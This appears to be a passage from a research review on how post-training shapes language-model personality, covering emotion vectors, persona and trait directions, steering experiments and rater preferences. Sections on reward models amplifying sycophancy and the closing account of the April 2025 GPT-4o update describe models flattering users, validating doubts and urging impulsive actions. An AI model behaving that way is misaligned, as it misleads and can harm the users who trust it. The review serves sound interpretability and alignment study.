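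The changes hardly depended on the prompt. Across the 171 emotions, the shifts on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with the shifts on charged ones, which were only somewhat larger. Post-training would produce this pattern if it added the same vector to every activation at that colon, because each emotion would then shift by about the same amount on every prompt. That vector could represent a mood that the Assistant carries into every conversation, or a plainer style of writing that happens to resemble the gloomy stories more than the playful ones.

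The shift seems to extend beyond the start of the Assistant's turn. In a separate experiment, the researchers measured the "blissful" vector while each model read a user's description of 64 activities, from proofreading to planning a terrorist attack. The post-trained model's value was lower for all 64. The Assistant's character may affect how the model reads other people's words as well as how it writes its own. Post-training could also have produced this result by shifting the model's activations in general, independently of the Assistant.

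A vector may also be tracking someone else's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, and just before a reply to a bereaved user, that may well be the user's grief. This probably doesn't explain most of the rise in sadness, because sadness rose nearly as much on neutral questions, which gave the vectors no grief to track.

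The base model's five highest scores at the colon were for "empathetic", "sympathetic", "compassionate", "refreshed" and "loving". A prompt formatted as a conversation with an assistant was therefore enough to make the model represent something kind before any post-training. After post-training, "empathetic" and "sympathetic" were still the top two. Scores for different emotions aren't strictly comparable, because each vector has its own baseline, but the two models' profiles were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, concludes that the model inherits its emotion vectors from pretraining and that post-training shapes how they activate.

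### Comparison with low neuroticism

A gloomier and more vulnerable Assistant only partly conflicts with the low neuroticism scores of post-trained models on questionnaires, because the changes are mixed across the facets of neuroticism. The next table averages the changes for the emotion words closest to each facet. This is an inference from emotion vectors, not a Big Five measurement, and a different choice of words would change the figures.

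| Facet | Emotion words | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | anxious, worried, nervous, tense | +0.013 |
| Hostility | angry, frustrated, bitter, hostile | −0.002 |
| Depression | depressed, sad, gloomy, lonely | +0.024 |
| Self-consciousness | self-conscious, ashamed, embarrassed, humiliated | −0.007 |
| Vulnerability | vulnerable, stressed, overwhelmed, panicked | +0.015 |

Impulsiveness has no close match among the 171 words. Of the other five facets, depression, vulnerability and anxiety rose, while self-consciousness fell and hostility fell very slightly.

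The fall in hostility depends heavily on which emotion words are measured. "Angry" and "frustrated" barely changed (+0.001 and +0.002). The large falls were in "exasperated" (−0.020), "impatient" (−0.025) and "spiteful" (−0.030). Spite is at least as much a sign of low agreeableness as of neuroticism. The Assistant therefore seems to have become less contemptuous and impatient, but about as angry as before. The lack of change in anger makes some sense, because the "angry" vector became active in training transcripts when the Assistant refused harmful requests.

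With post-training, "anxious" rose from −0.012 to 0.003 and "serene" rose from 0.019 to 0.041, so "anxious" was still far below "serene". A single neuroticism score can't represent both increases, because it puts calm and anxiety at opposite ends of one scale. Scores on the two vectors can rise together because each vector tracks a separate concept. If post-trained replies are more reflective about feelings of all kinds, scores for many of the quieter emotions could rise at once.

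The "vulnerable" emotion vector comes from stories about characters who feel exposed, while vulnerability in the Big Five means coping poorly with stress. Someone can feel exposed and still cope well, so a rise on this vector doesn't imply more Big Five vulnerability.

Agreeableness fits the familiar profile better. The Assistant became more agreeable mainly by becoming less antagonistic. Five antagonistic words (spiteful, vindictive, contemptuous, greedy and smug) fell by 0.023 on average, while five warm ones (compassionate, empathetic, sympathetic, kind and loving) rose by 0.008. In the published examples, the post-trained model contradicts its users more bluntly than the base model does, even though "obstinate" and "stubborn" also fell sharply, which would normally suggest more deference. It may have learned to disagree without sounding stubborn.

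Some of the largest falls, in "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "cheerful", belong to extraversion. The questionnaire studies had found no such fall.

These comparisons have two limitations. First, Sofroniew and colleagues also made vectors from dialogues, for the emotions of whoever is speaking, and these agreed well with the story vectors for most emotions but notably less for "loving" and "calm", which are among the most relevant to this profile. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be unusual. In Hollowell's comparison of Gemma 2 models, the emotional shifts from base to post-trained model differed between the three sizes and were at most weakly related to Claude's. The brooding tone may therefore be a result of Anthropic's training and not typical of assistants.

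### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

The most similar experiment on an open model concerns politics. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. She found the direction by training a classifier on the post-trained model's layer 18 (of 32) activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. She then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...", and projected their activations onto the direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

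| Partisan score | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The mean barely moved, but the spread shrank to less than a third. The base model wrote as a different speaker for each sentence. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank, which gave the highest score, and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we", which gave the lowest. The post-trained model described both organisations as an outsider would. The Heritage Foundation sentence accounts for over a quarter of the base model's variance, but without it the standard deviation would still be about 0.20.

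The same could happen with a personality trait. A base model might write very warm letters from grandparents and very cold ones from debt collectors, and post-training might move both towards a polite, moderate tone without changing the average warmth. Comparing only the means would miss this change. A narrower range of default output would also fit the finding by Han and colleagues that post-trained models describe themselves more consistently.

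Part of the narrowing may be an artefact, though. Tam doesn't report which token she measured or whether she used the chat template with the post-trained model. The post-trained model's outputs restart the sentence instead of continuing it, which suggests that it treated each prompt as a user's message. If she used the template and measured at the last token, that token would have been the same marker for all 84 prompts in the post-trained model but would have varied between prompts in the base model, which alone could reduce the spread. She also doesn't mention controlling for activation size.

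The post-trained model's mean is also a warning about what a projection measures. Its score of 0.169 is higher than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080, yet its answers were balanced. Tam investigated by training a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and dividing the score into parts:

0.169 ≈ 0.114 (the autoencoder's constant) + 0.041 (its active features) + 0.013 (reconstruction error)

She attributes the constant to where congressional tweets fall along the direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average tweet from either party scores below 0.114. The constant is also the same for both models, so the rise of 0.068 between them must come from the features and the error.

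The post-trained model scored as slightly Republican partly because it writes formal lists. A single feature supplied 79% of the features' total contribution, and the tweets on which it was most active had numbered points, cited sources and a formal tone. Eighteen of the top twenty were by Republicans. Five features that Tam linked to recognisable political content were inactive in the post-trained model on all 84 prompts.

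A personality direction could also pick up writing style. If stories about brooding characters have longer sentences and fewer exclamation marks than stories about playful ones, a model that switches to a sober style will appear more brooding on that direction. Sofroniew and colleagues removed directions that vary in neutral dialogues, which should help, but emotion and writing style occur together so often that no such procedure can separate them completely.

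Post-training seems to have weakened the connection between the partisan direction and the model's output, or made it more selective. Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection. When she added a political feature to the activations, the base model adopted the corresponding views, while the post-trained model kept giving balanced descriptions. But her earlier work showed that adding the full partisan direction does change what the post-trained model writes, sometimes reversing its stance.

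### Projections onto Big Five directions

A search found no studies that compare the default outputs of a base model and its post-trained version on Big Five directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* covers both kinds of model, but it measures how much a trait increases when researchers add a vector. In the previous section's notation, that increase depends on g, how strongly the later layers respond to a direction. A default projection measures a(x), how active the direction is without an added vector. Post-training could lower one and leave the other unchanged. The study's traits, such as "evil", also aren't Big Five traits.

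Nothing prevents researchers from making the missing measurement, since base and post-trained versions of several open models are available. They could extract directions for each trait from both models and give both the same plain-text prompts, most of them about everyday subjects. To put the scores on a common scale, they could place each model's default between its own two poles:

position = (default − low pole) / (high pole − low pole)

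where the poles are that model's average projections under prompts that suppress and elicit the trait. Suppose a base model's poles are at 1 and 5 and its default is at 2, and the post-trained model's poles are at 2 and 10 and its default is at 4. The raw projection has doubled, but both models are a quarter of the way up their own range. The researchers would also need the spread across prompts, the scores on each other's text, and a control direction for formality.

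Whether a trait appears to rise or fall could depend on how it is defined. If another model changed as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, its default would probably move towards Feng and colleagues' "nervous" pole, which hardly includes hostility, and its measured neuroticism would rise. Measured neuroticism would fall in the same model if the direction were based mainly on irritability and impatience.

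## Whether base and post-trained models share the same trait directions

A shift along a trait direction can be misleading if the base and post-trained models represent the trait along different directions, so researchers have tested how similar those directions are.

An early comparison, from 2023, used Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which Meta trained with RLHF. Each model processed multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, power-seeking and agreeableness, once with the answer that fits the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. For each behaviour, the researcher averaged the difference between the activations at the two answers to get a direction, then compared the two models' directions layer by layer.

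In the earliest layers, the cosine similarity between the two models' directions was near 1. It then fell, climbed back to about 0.9 around layer 11 for some behaviours, and fell again. The early agreement is unsurprising, because activations there still mostly reflect the current token, which is the same for both models. The agreement around layer 11 is more informative. From about that depth, the directions also changed more smoothly from layer to layer, and the researcher suggested that the models had by then extracted the information needed to represent an abstract concept. But this was a rough, one-day experiment, and the models only read answers rather than writing in character.

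### Three ways to compare directions

The Llama 2 experiment relied on the cosine similarity between directions extracted separately from each model. A value near 1 is good evidence that the same method finds the same direction in both, but it doesn't show that either model uses that direction when generating text. A low value is harder to interpret, because extraction errors also lower the similarity.

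Researchers can also steer one model with a direction from the other. If the trait increases, the later layers of the steered model respond to that direction. The result can depend on which model supplies the direction. Suppose the base model represents patience along a direction u, and post-training leaves u in place but builds a separate direction w for the Assistant's patience. Steering the post-trained model with u would still increase patience, but steering the base model with w would have no effect, so only the experiment on the base model would show that w was new.

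Even successful steering of the base model could hide something new. Suppose instead that

w = 0.6u + 0.8n

where n is a new direction at right angles to u, and all three have length 1. Adding w to the base model's activations pushes them 0.6 along u, which may be enough to make the text noticeably more patient. Yet n accounts for 64% of w's squared length (0.8²). Steering can show that two models have something in common, but not how much.

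Researchers can also compare how the two models organise a whole set of characters or traits. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes many vectors and finds the direction, or component, along which they differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. If the main components match, the two models organise the set in a similar way. A mismatch is weaker evidence of a difference, because components with nearly equal variance can swap order. Suppose the characters have a variance of 5.0 along warmth and 4.9 along formality in one model, and the reverse in the other. The first components would have a cosine similarity of 0, although the two models are almost the same. The components also depend on which characters the researchers include.

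### How the Assistant Axis is built

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to find where the Assistant lies among other characters in three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and oracle. For each role, it answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for 1,200 answers in total.

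A judge model sorted the answers by how completely the tested model had taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over each set of answers to get a role vector. Many roles produced two vectors, one from answers in which the model was fully in character and one from answers in which it still identified itself as an AI. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variation among these vectors. The first component was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. The later components were less consistent.

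Lu and colleagues located the default Assistant on these components by having the models answer the same questions with no system prompt, or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". They scaled each component from 0, for the role with the lowest projection, to 1, for the role with the highest. The default was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On the other nine of the top ten, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, where 0.50 is the midpoint.

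The Assistant is therefore extreme in one respect and fairly ordinary in the others. The selection account predicts roughly this, since giving more weight to existing characters can move the default to the edge of their range but not beyond it. But this is a weak test, because the post-trained model played all the characters, and post-training could have widened their range. The first component may also partly reflect the study's design. Some role vectors come from answers in which the model still called itself an AI, so the vectors could easily differ in how fully the model had dropped the Assistant character.

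Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

axis = mean(default answers) − mean(fully played roles)

Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. They recommend this definition over the first component because the component's meaning can vary. The default fell at one end of the component in Llama 3.3 70B but not in Llama 3.1 70B. Both models are the same size and come from the same developer, so a difference in post-training may be enough to change which axis comes first.

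### Traits near the default Assistant

Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits, using pairs of prompts that encourage or discourage each one. For each model, the table shows the five trait vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the default Assistant's activation and the five with the lowest.

| Model | Closest to the default | Furthest from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
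| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

These lists broadly fit the agreeable, stable profile. "Calm" and "patient" suggest low neuroticism, "generous" and "supportive" suggest high agreeableness, and "petty" is among the furthest traits in two models. But Llama's Assistant is mainly warm, while Gemma's is mainly calm and orderly, with no clearly warm trait in its top five. Conscientiousness is at least as prominent as agreeableness in Gemma and Qwen, although the questionnaire studies gave conflicting results on whether post-training raises it.

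Many of the furthest traits involve joking or not taking things seriously. This resembles the large fall in "playful" between the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the table gives the default's position only in post-trained models, so it can't show that the default moved.

### Base Gemma with borrowed text

Lu and colleagues also looked for the same components in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They gave the base model the answers that the post-trained model had written as bards, consultants and other characters, instead of having it write its own, and repeated the rest of the procedure on its activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the default Assistant's answers again fell at one end of the first component. They conclude that base models probably already have these axes and get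 them from the pretraining text.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because both models read identical text and much of their agreement could come from that text. A bard's answers are full of metaphors and a reviewer's are full of criteria, so any model that distinguishes poetry from reports should separate the two. The result shows that base Gemma distinguishes between characters in text it reads, but not that it would vary along the same axes when writing its own characters.

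Lu and colleagues also report that the two models' vectors for each individual role had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because all activations at one layer tend to have a large part in common. The researchers describe subtracting the average only as a preparation for PCA, so the role vectors they compared may still have contained this common part. If so, the vectors would look alike whatever the role. For example, suppose a role's vector is (20, 1) in one model and (20, −1) in the other, and the average over all roles is (20, 0) in both. The cosine similarity is 0.995, even though the role differs from the average in opposite directions in the two models.

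The similarity of the components is more trustworthy because it excludes the common part. Even so, for each of the three components, the base and post-trained models share only three of the ten roles that Lu and colleagues list at the component's two ends.

A fairer test would have the base model write the answers itself, with a short description of the character in place of a system prompt. The two models would then produce different text, so agreement between their components would be much harder to attribute to shared text.

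### Steering base models with the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also added the Assistant Axis from post-trained models to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Transferring from post-trained to base models is more useful for detecting a new direction than the reverse, because a base model shouldn't respond to a direction that only post-training created.

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete. Some openings were about the speaker's purpose, such as "My job is to", and others were about the speaker's traits, such as "I would describe myself as". The researchers collected 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

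Steering towards the Assistant made the speakers increasingly likely to have supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to have a religious purpose. In both models, more of them described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful, which the judge counted as agreeableness. Self-descriptions in the neuroticism and extraversion categories became less common in Gemma, as did those in the openness category in Llama.

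The axis was thus already associated with helpful people in the base models, before any post-training. This is some of the most direct evidence for the selection account, because the axis came from a post-trained model and the speakers it produced were human. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors also came from a post-trained model and affected the base model's choices.

The fall in neuroticism is harder to interpret because the judge's categories differ from the Big Five. Its neuroticism category included "anxious" and "moody", but also "lazy" and "selfish", which are closer to low conscientiousness and low agreeableness, respectively. "Calm" and "patient" counted as introversion. Fewer neurotic self-descriptions in Gemma could therefore mean only that the speakers said fewer bad things about themselves. The judge also counted only the first three traits in each completion, so an increase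 in one category tends to reduce the others. Because "helpful" counted as agreeable, an axis built from a helpful assistant could also raise measured agreeableness more easily.

The results also depended on the choice of axis. When Lu and colleagues steered base Gemma with the first component instead, its self-descriptions leaned slightly more towards conscientiousness. In Llama 3.1 70B, where that component didn't clearly correspond to the Assistant, the results were ambiguous.

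Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant Axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The experiment supports the claim that these characters are one source, but it doesn't show that they are the main one. Only the parts of the axis that a base model already uses can affect its completions, so the parts added during post-training would have no visible effect, however large they were.

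### Trait directions during pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows trait directions from near the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. It mainly studies OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released many checkpoints. The four traits it covers are evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Sycophancy and impoliteness both relate to agreeableness, but none of the four corresponds to neuroticism.

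A base model can't follow a system prompt, so the researchers wrote about a character called Alex. They described him as wanting to cause harm in one version and as having strong ethics in another. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". A judge model kept only the continuations that were coherent and expressed the intended trait. The researchers then computed the vector as a difference of means.

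To test the vectors, the researchers added them to the activations while the model continued neutral prompts, using the formula

h ← h + c × μ × v / |v|

where μ is the typical length of an activation in the model being steered. Dividing by |v| removes the vector's own length, so c is the size of the push as a fraction of a typical activation. For most traits c was 0.5, which is a large push. The effect is the increase in the judge's score, out of 100.

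The first two checkpoints, after 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, gave no usable vectors because the text was incoherent or didn't express the trait. By about 12.6 billion tokens, which the researchers put at 0.22% of pretraining, vectors for three traits worked, raising evil by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9. The first humour vector came later, at 21 billion tokens, and had no clear effect. By the end of pretraining, the effect for humour was still only 5.3 points.

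The directions may have existed before these dates, since the method requires a model that can write coherent text. The researchers also tested random vectors and vectors made from the same text with the trait labels shuffled as controls. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. This is good evidence that the model acquires the directions without assistant training.

### How much an early direction resembles a later one

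The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but even that is very unlikely to be chance. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of this size, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the average.

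This calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over all dimensions. Real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, which makes unrelated vectors more alike. If the variation were effectively confined to 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.1 and a similarity of 0.3 would be less remarkable. But the similarity between successive checkpoints stayed high, which suggests that later training changed the directions gradually and didn't replace them.

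But with a similarity of 0.3, the two directions are still very different. A push of length 1 along the early direction moves the activation 0.3 along the final direction and 0.95 (the square root of 1 − 0.3²) at right angles to it. If only the part along the final direction mattered, we would expect the early vector to have about 30% of the final vector's effect.

The actual proportions in the finished assistant were very different. The earliest evil vector raised the score by 0.09 points, less than 1% of the 11.30-point increase from the vector taken at the end of pretraining. The proportion was 8% for impoliteness (0.79 against 9.61 points) and 66% for sycophancy (4.71 against 7.11). The effect of steering is probably not proportional to the size of the useful push. A small push may change almost nothing, while a larger one can lead the model to write one malicious sentence and then continue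 writing maliciously.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes very early vectors as still effective in the final assistant, but this is true mainly of sycophancy. The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect, but the difference is only 0.09 points out of 100, which is too small to notice. For impoliteness, the first vector with a statistically significant effect on the final assistant came from about halfway through pretraining. Much of what the assistant inherits seems to have formed well after the first 0.22% of pretraining.

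The way researchers elicit a trait also affects its direction. Besides the evil vector from character descriptions, they extracted two more from the finished base model, one from dialogues and one from short stories. All three worked, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. They also brought out different kinds of evil. The character-description vector produced more attacks by people with wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

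A similarity of 0.5 between the trait vectors of a base model and its post-trained version could come entirely from using different prompts. Random error matters much less, because changing only the judge model gave vectors with similarities of 0.93 or more. Successful steering also doesn't show that the two models share a single direction, because quite different directions can raise the same score even within one model.

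### Steering the post-trained versions

The developers of OLMo 3 trained the assistant in three stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR, and released a checkpoint after each. For each checkpoint, the table compares how much the finished base model's vector and the checkpoint's own vector raised each trait.

| Trait | Source of the vector | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Base model | 24.04 | 12.62 | 11.30 |
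| Evil | Same checkpoint | 32.32 | 17.18 | 19.36 |
| Sycophantic | Base model | 9.79 | 7.70 | 7.11 |
| Sycophantic | Same checkpoint | 41.52 | 26.07 | 20.14 |
| Impolite | Base model | 20.01 | 10.30 | 9.61 |
| Impolite | Same checkpoint | 2.52 | 17.77 | 20.60 |
| Humorous | Base model | 6.41 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| Humorous | Same checkpoint | 23.27 | 11.04 | 8.59 |

All four vectors from the base model had a statistically significant effect on the post-trained assistant. A direction that the model learned from passages about a character called Alex still changed how the Assistant answered in its own voice. This is strong evidence that post-training doesn't erase the base model's directions. The researchers go further and conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

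The second half of that conclusion is less certain, because the assistant's own vectors were more effective. For evil, sycophancy and humour, the researchers used the same layer and strength for both vectors, so we can compare them directly. In the final assistant, the base vector had 58% of the effect of the assistant's own vector for evil, 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humour. The difference could come from something that post-training added, or from the change from passages about Alex to conversations, since a change of format alone can produce quite different vectors.

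The DPO results fit a change in volume better than a change in direction. Between SFT and DPO, the effect on evil fell by 48% with the base vector and by 47% with the checkpoint's own vector. The corresponding falls were 51% and 53% for humour, and 21% and 37% for sycophancy. If DPO had turned the trait directions, the base vectors should have lost more of their effect than the newly extracted ones. They lost about as much for evil and humour, and less for sycophancy. DPO seems to have made the model less responsive to both sets of vectors.

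In the SFT checkpoint, the base model's vector raised impoliteness by 20 points, while the checkpoint's own vector had almost no effect (2.52). The researchers attribute the weak effect to polite training examples suppressing the trait, but the SFT model could evidently still be rude. A likelier explanation is that it rarely acted rude when a prompt told it to, which made its own vector poor. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used a later layer and stronger steering for the base vector, but the difference is very large.

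### Weaker steering and a changed default

The researchers say that suppression is concentrated at DPO. With the base vectors, every trait falls more between SFT and DPO than between DPO and RLVR, though the two falls are closer for humour (3.2 and 2.0 points).

Comparisons with the base model are less clear. The researchers retuned the steering strength for post-trained models, except for sycophancy and humour, where they kept the same layer and strength. The base model's sycophancy vector raised sycophancy by 16.2 points in the base model, 9.8 after SFT and 7.7 after DPO, with the largest fall at SFT. The humour vector's effect rose slightly at SFT and then fell. The base model continued passages about Alex while the post-trained models answered in chat format, which may explain part of the change at SFT.

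It is also unclear whether there was any overall suppression when each model was steered with its own vector. The final assistant was easier to steer than the base model towards evil (19.4 points against 16.5), sycophancy (20.1 against 16.2) and humour (8.6 against 5.3). Only steering towards impoliteness became harder. The researchers attribute the increases after SFT to vectors being easier to extract from models that follow instructions.

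A larger problem for questions about default character is that all these figures measure the effect of steering:

effect = steered score − default score

Suppose the default score is 10 before DPO and steering raises it to 30, an effect of 20. The table shows three ways DPO could halve that effect.

| After DPO | Default score | Steered score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default falls | 2 | 12 | 10 |
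| The default stays the same | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| The default rises | 20 | 30 | 10 |

For evil, the natural interpretation is resistance to steering, because the unsteered base model scored only about 1.5 out of 100 and the default had almost no room to fall. DPO may have made the Assistant harder to steer toward evil without making its ordinary answers any kinder. Sycophancy could have moved either way, and the steering effects alone don't show which.

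### The replication on Apertus

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Vectors for three traits already existed at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from different kinds of prompt again had cosine similarities below 0.5. As in OLMo 3, sadism became more common in the evil text as pretraining went on, but OLMo 3's decline in indirect forms of sycophancy didn't recur.

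In the post-trained Apertus model, the vectors from the finished base model raised sycophancy by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7, but evil by only 4.5. The researchers describe this as less suppression than in OLMo 3, except for evil. However, they pushed much harder on the post-trained model than on the base model. For impoliteness, they used a push 0.70 times the typical activation length in the post-trained model and 0.15 times in the base model, and for sycophancy, 0.50 and 0.20 times. The large effects show that the base model's directions still work after post-training in a second model family, but because the pushes were unequal, the comparison doesn't measure how much resistance post-training added.

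The push for evil was weaker, at 0.30, which may partly explain its small effect. Some early vectors had a slightly larger effect at 0.60, but none raised evil by more than 9.2 points. The study compares only the base model with the finished assistant, so it can't show whether preference training caused the resistance in Apertus.

### When steering fails

If steering with a direction has no effect, the model may lack the trait, or it may have the trait in a form that the direction doesn't capture. Three other studies suggest that the second case is common.

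*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested whether steering can change which software tool a model calls. Steering was ineffective in a base model with 270 million parameters, even though a sparse autoencoder found more tool-specific features in it than in the post-trained version. Across the models tested, directions from post-trained versions were 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely aligned with the output direction for the intended token as those from base versions, measured at the last layer used for steering. Post-training may therefore connect an existing representation more directly to the words the model writes. If personality traits work in the same way, a base model could represent calm well and still respond weakly to steering.

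*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a model doesn't display a trait clearly enough for the standard method to extract a direction. The researchers recovered one by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model. This supports the explanation of the impoliteness result above, where the SFT model's own vector failed but the base model's worked. They leave the question of whether a model's whole arrangement of traits survives fine-tuning to future research.

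Extraction can also fail when a model can show the behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted directions with vectors trained to produce a behaviour, across nine behaviours and 18 models. The researchers tried three extraction methods, including difference of means, each at one layer or at all layers. The best extracted direction came close to the trained vectors only for writing in bullet points, where the scores were 0.88 and 0.89. For writing in French, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic, the extracted directions did no better than the unmodified model, while the trained vectors scored between 0.19 and 0.43.

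This result is relevant to personality because a pirate and a grumpy critic are characters. The weak transfer of humour in OLMo 3, for instance, could be a failure to find the right vector. But training finds whatever vector produces the behaviour, and that could be one that never occurs in the model's ordinary writing. Its success shows that the existing layers can produce a grumpy critic when pushed in the right way, which is a weaker claim than the selection account.

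## How preference training moves the model

Even if a base model has directions for warmth and calm, we wouldn't expect preference training to move the default output along them unless the comparisons reward those traits. Researchers have good evidence on whether raters favour agreement, mixed evidence on warmth and very little on calm.

### What human raters favour

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons between answers. Crowdworkers made the comparisons in HH-RLHF, ordinary users made those in Chatbot Arena, and annotators from five countries made those in Community Alignment. A grading model scored how far each answer went along with the user's claims, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The table compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

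| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters therefore mildly prefer agreement, often for good reason, because many of the users were right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what their instructions ask for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of correct users could reward agreement appropriately and still train a model to agree in general.

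An answer can agree with the user without being warm, and the evidence on whether people prefer warm answers is mixed. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that preferred answers in preference data are less warm, more socially distant and about 4% less human-like than rejected ones. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how helpful people thought they were or how much people liked them. In a pilot study for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants found an exercise coach more enjoyable and satisfying without empathy than with it. The empathetic coach expressed empathy in every message, though, which may have been too much.

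Length could also make raters seem fonder of warmth than they are. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature. A reply that acknowledges someone's worry before giving advice is usually longer than one that only gives advice.

There is one small result on calm, from the pre-study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), in which people read a conversation with either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot. They somewhat preferred the agreeable one as a teammate, with borderline significance (p = 0.050), and rated it much higher on emotional stability (5.39 against 3.33). If rude text also seems unstable, raters who reward agreeable answers will tend to reward calm ones too, and the two traits could rise together without any link between them inside the model. But the pre-study compared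 only one pair of chatbots.

### What reward models and AI judges favour

In RLHF, the reward model's scores affect the language model more directly than the raters' preferences do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested several public reward models on prompts where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher for about 30 to 40% of them.

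To test the effect of optimising for these scores, they had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore exaggerates whatever the reward model prefers in each situation, rather than making a model more agreeable everywhere.

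Developers can also replace human annotators with a language model, which may strengthen the effect on personality. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), AI annotators encouraged the same personality traits as human annotators, but more strongly. Human experts encouraged these traits less than non-experts did.

The instructions given to an AI judge can accidentally introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning, with a judge applying the rules for each value or its opposite.

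After 1,000 steps, models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposites and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The 3.0-point gap between the first two groups is small, but it had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and was still growing when training ended. These values were chosen because they were likely to produce this result. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap went in both directions.

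### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave user approval too much weight when training an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update reached all users by 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

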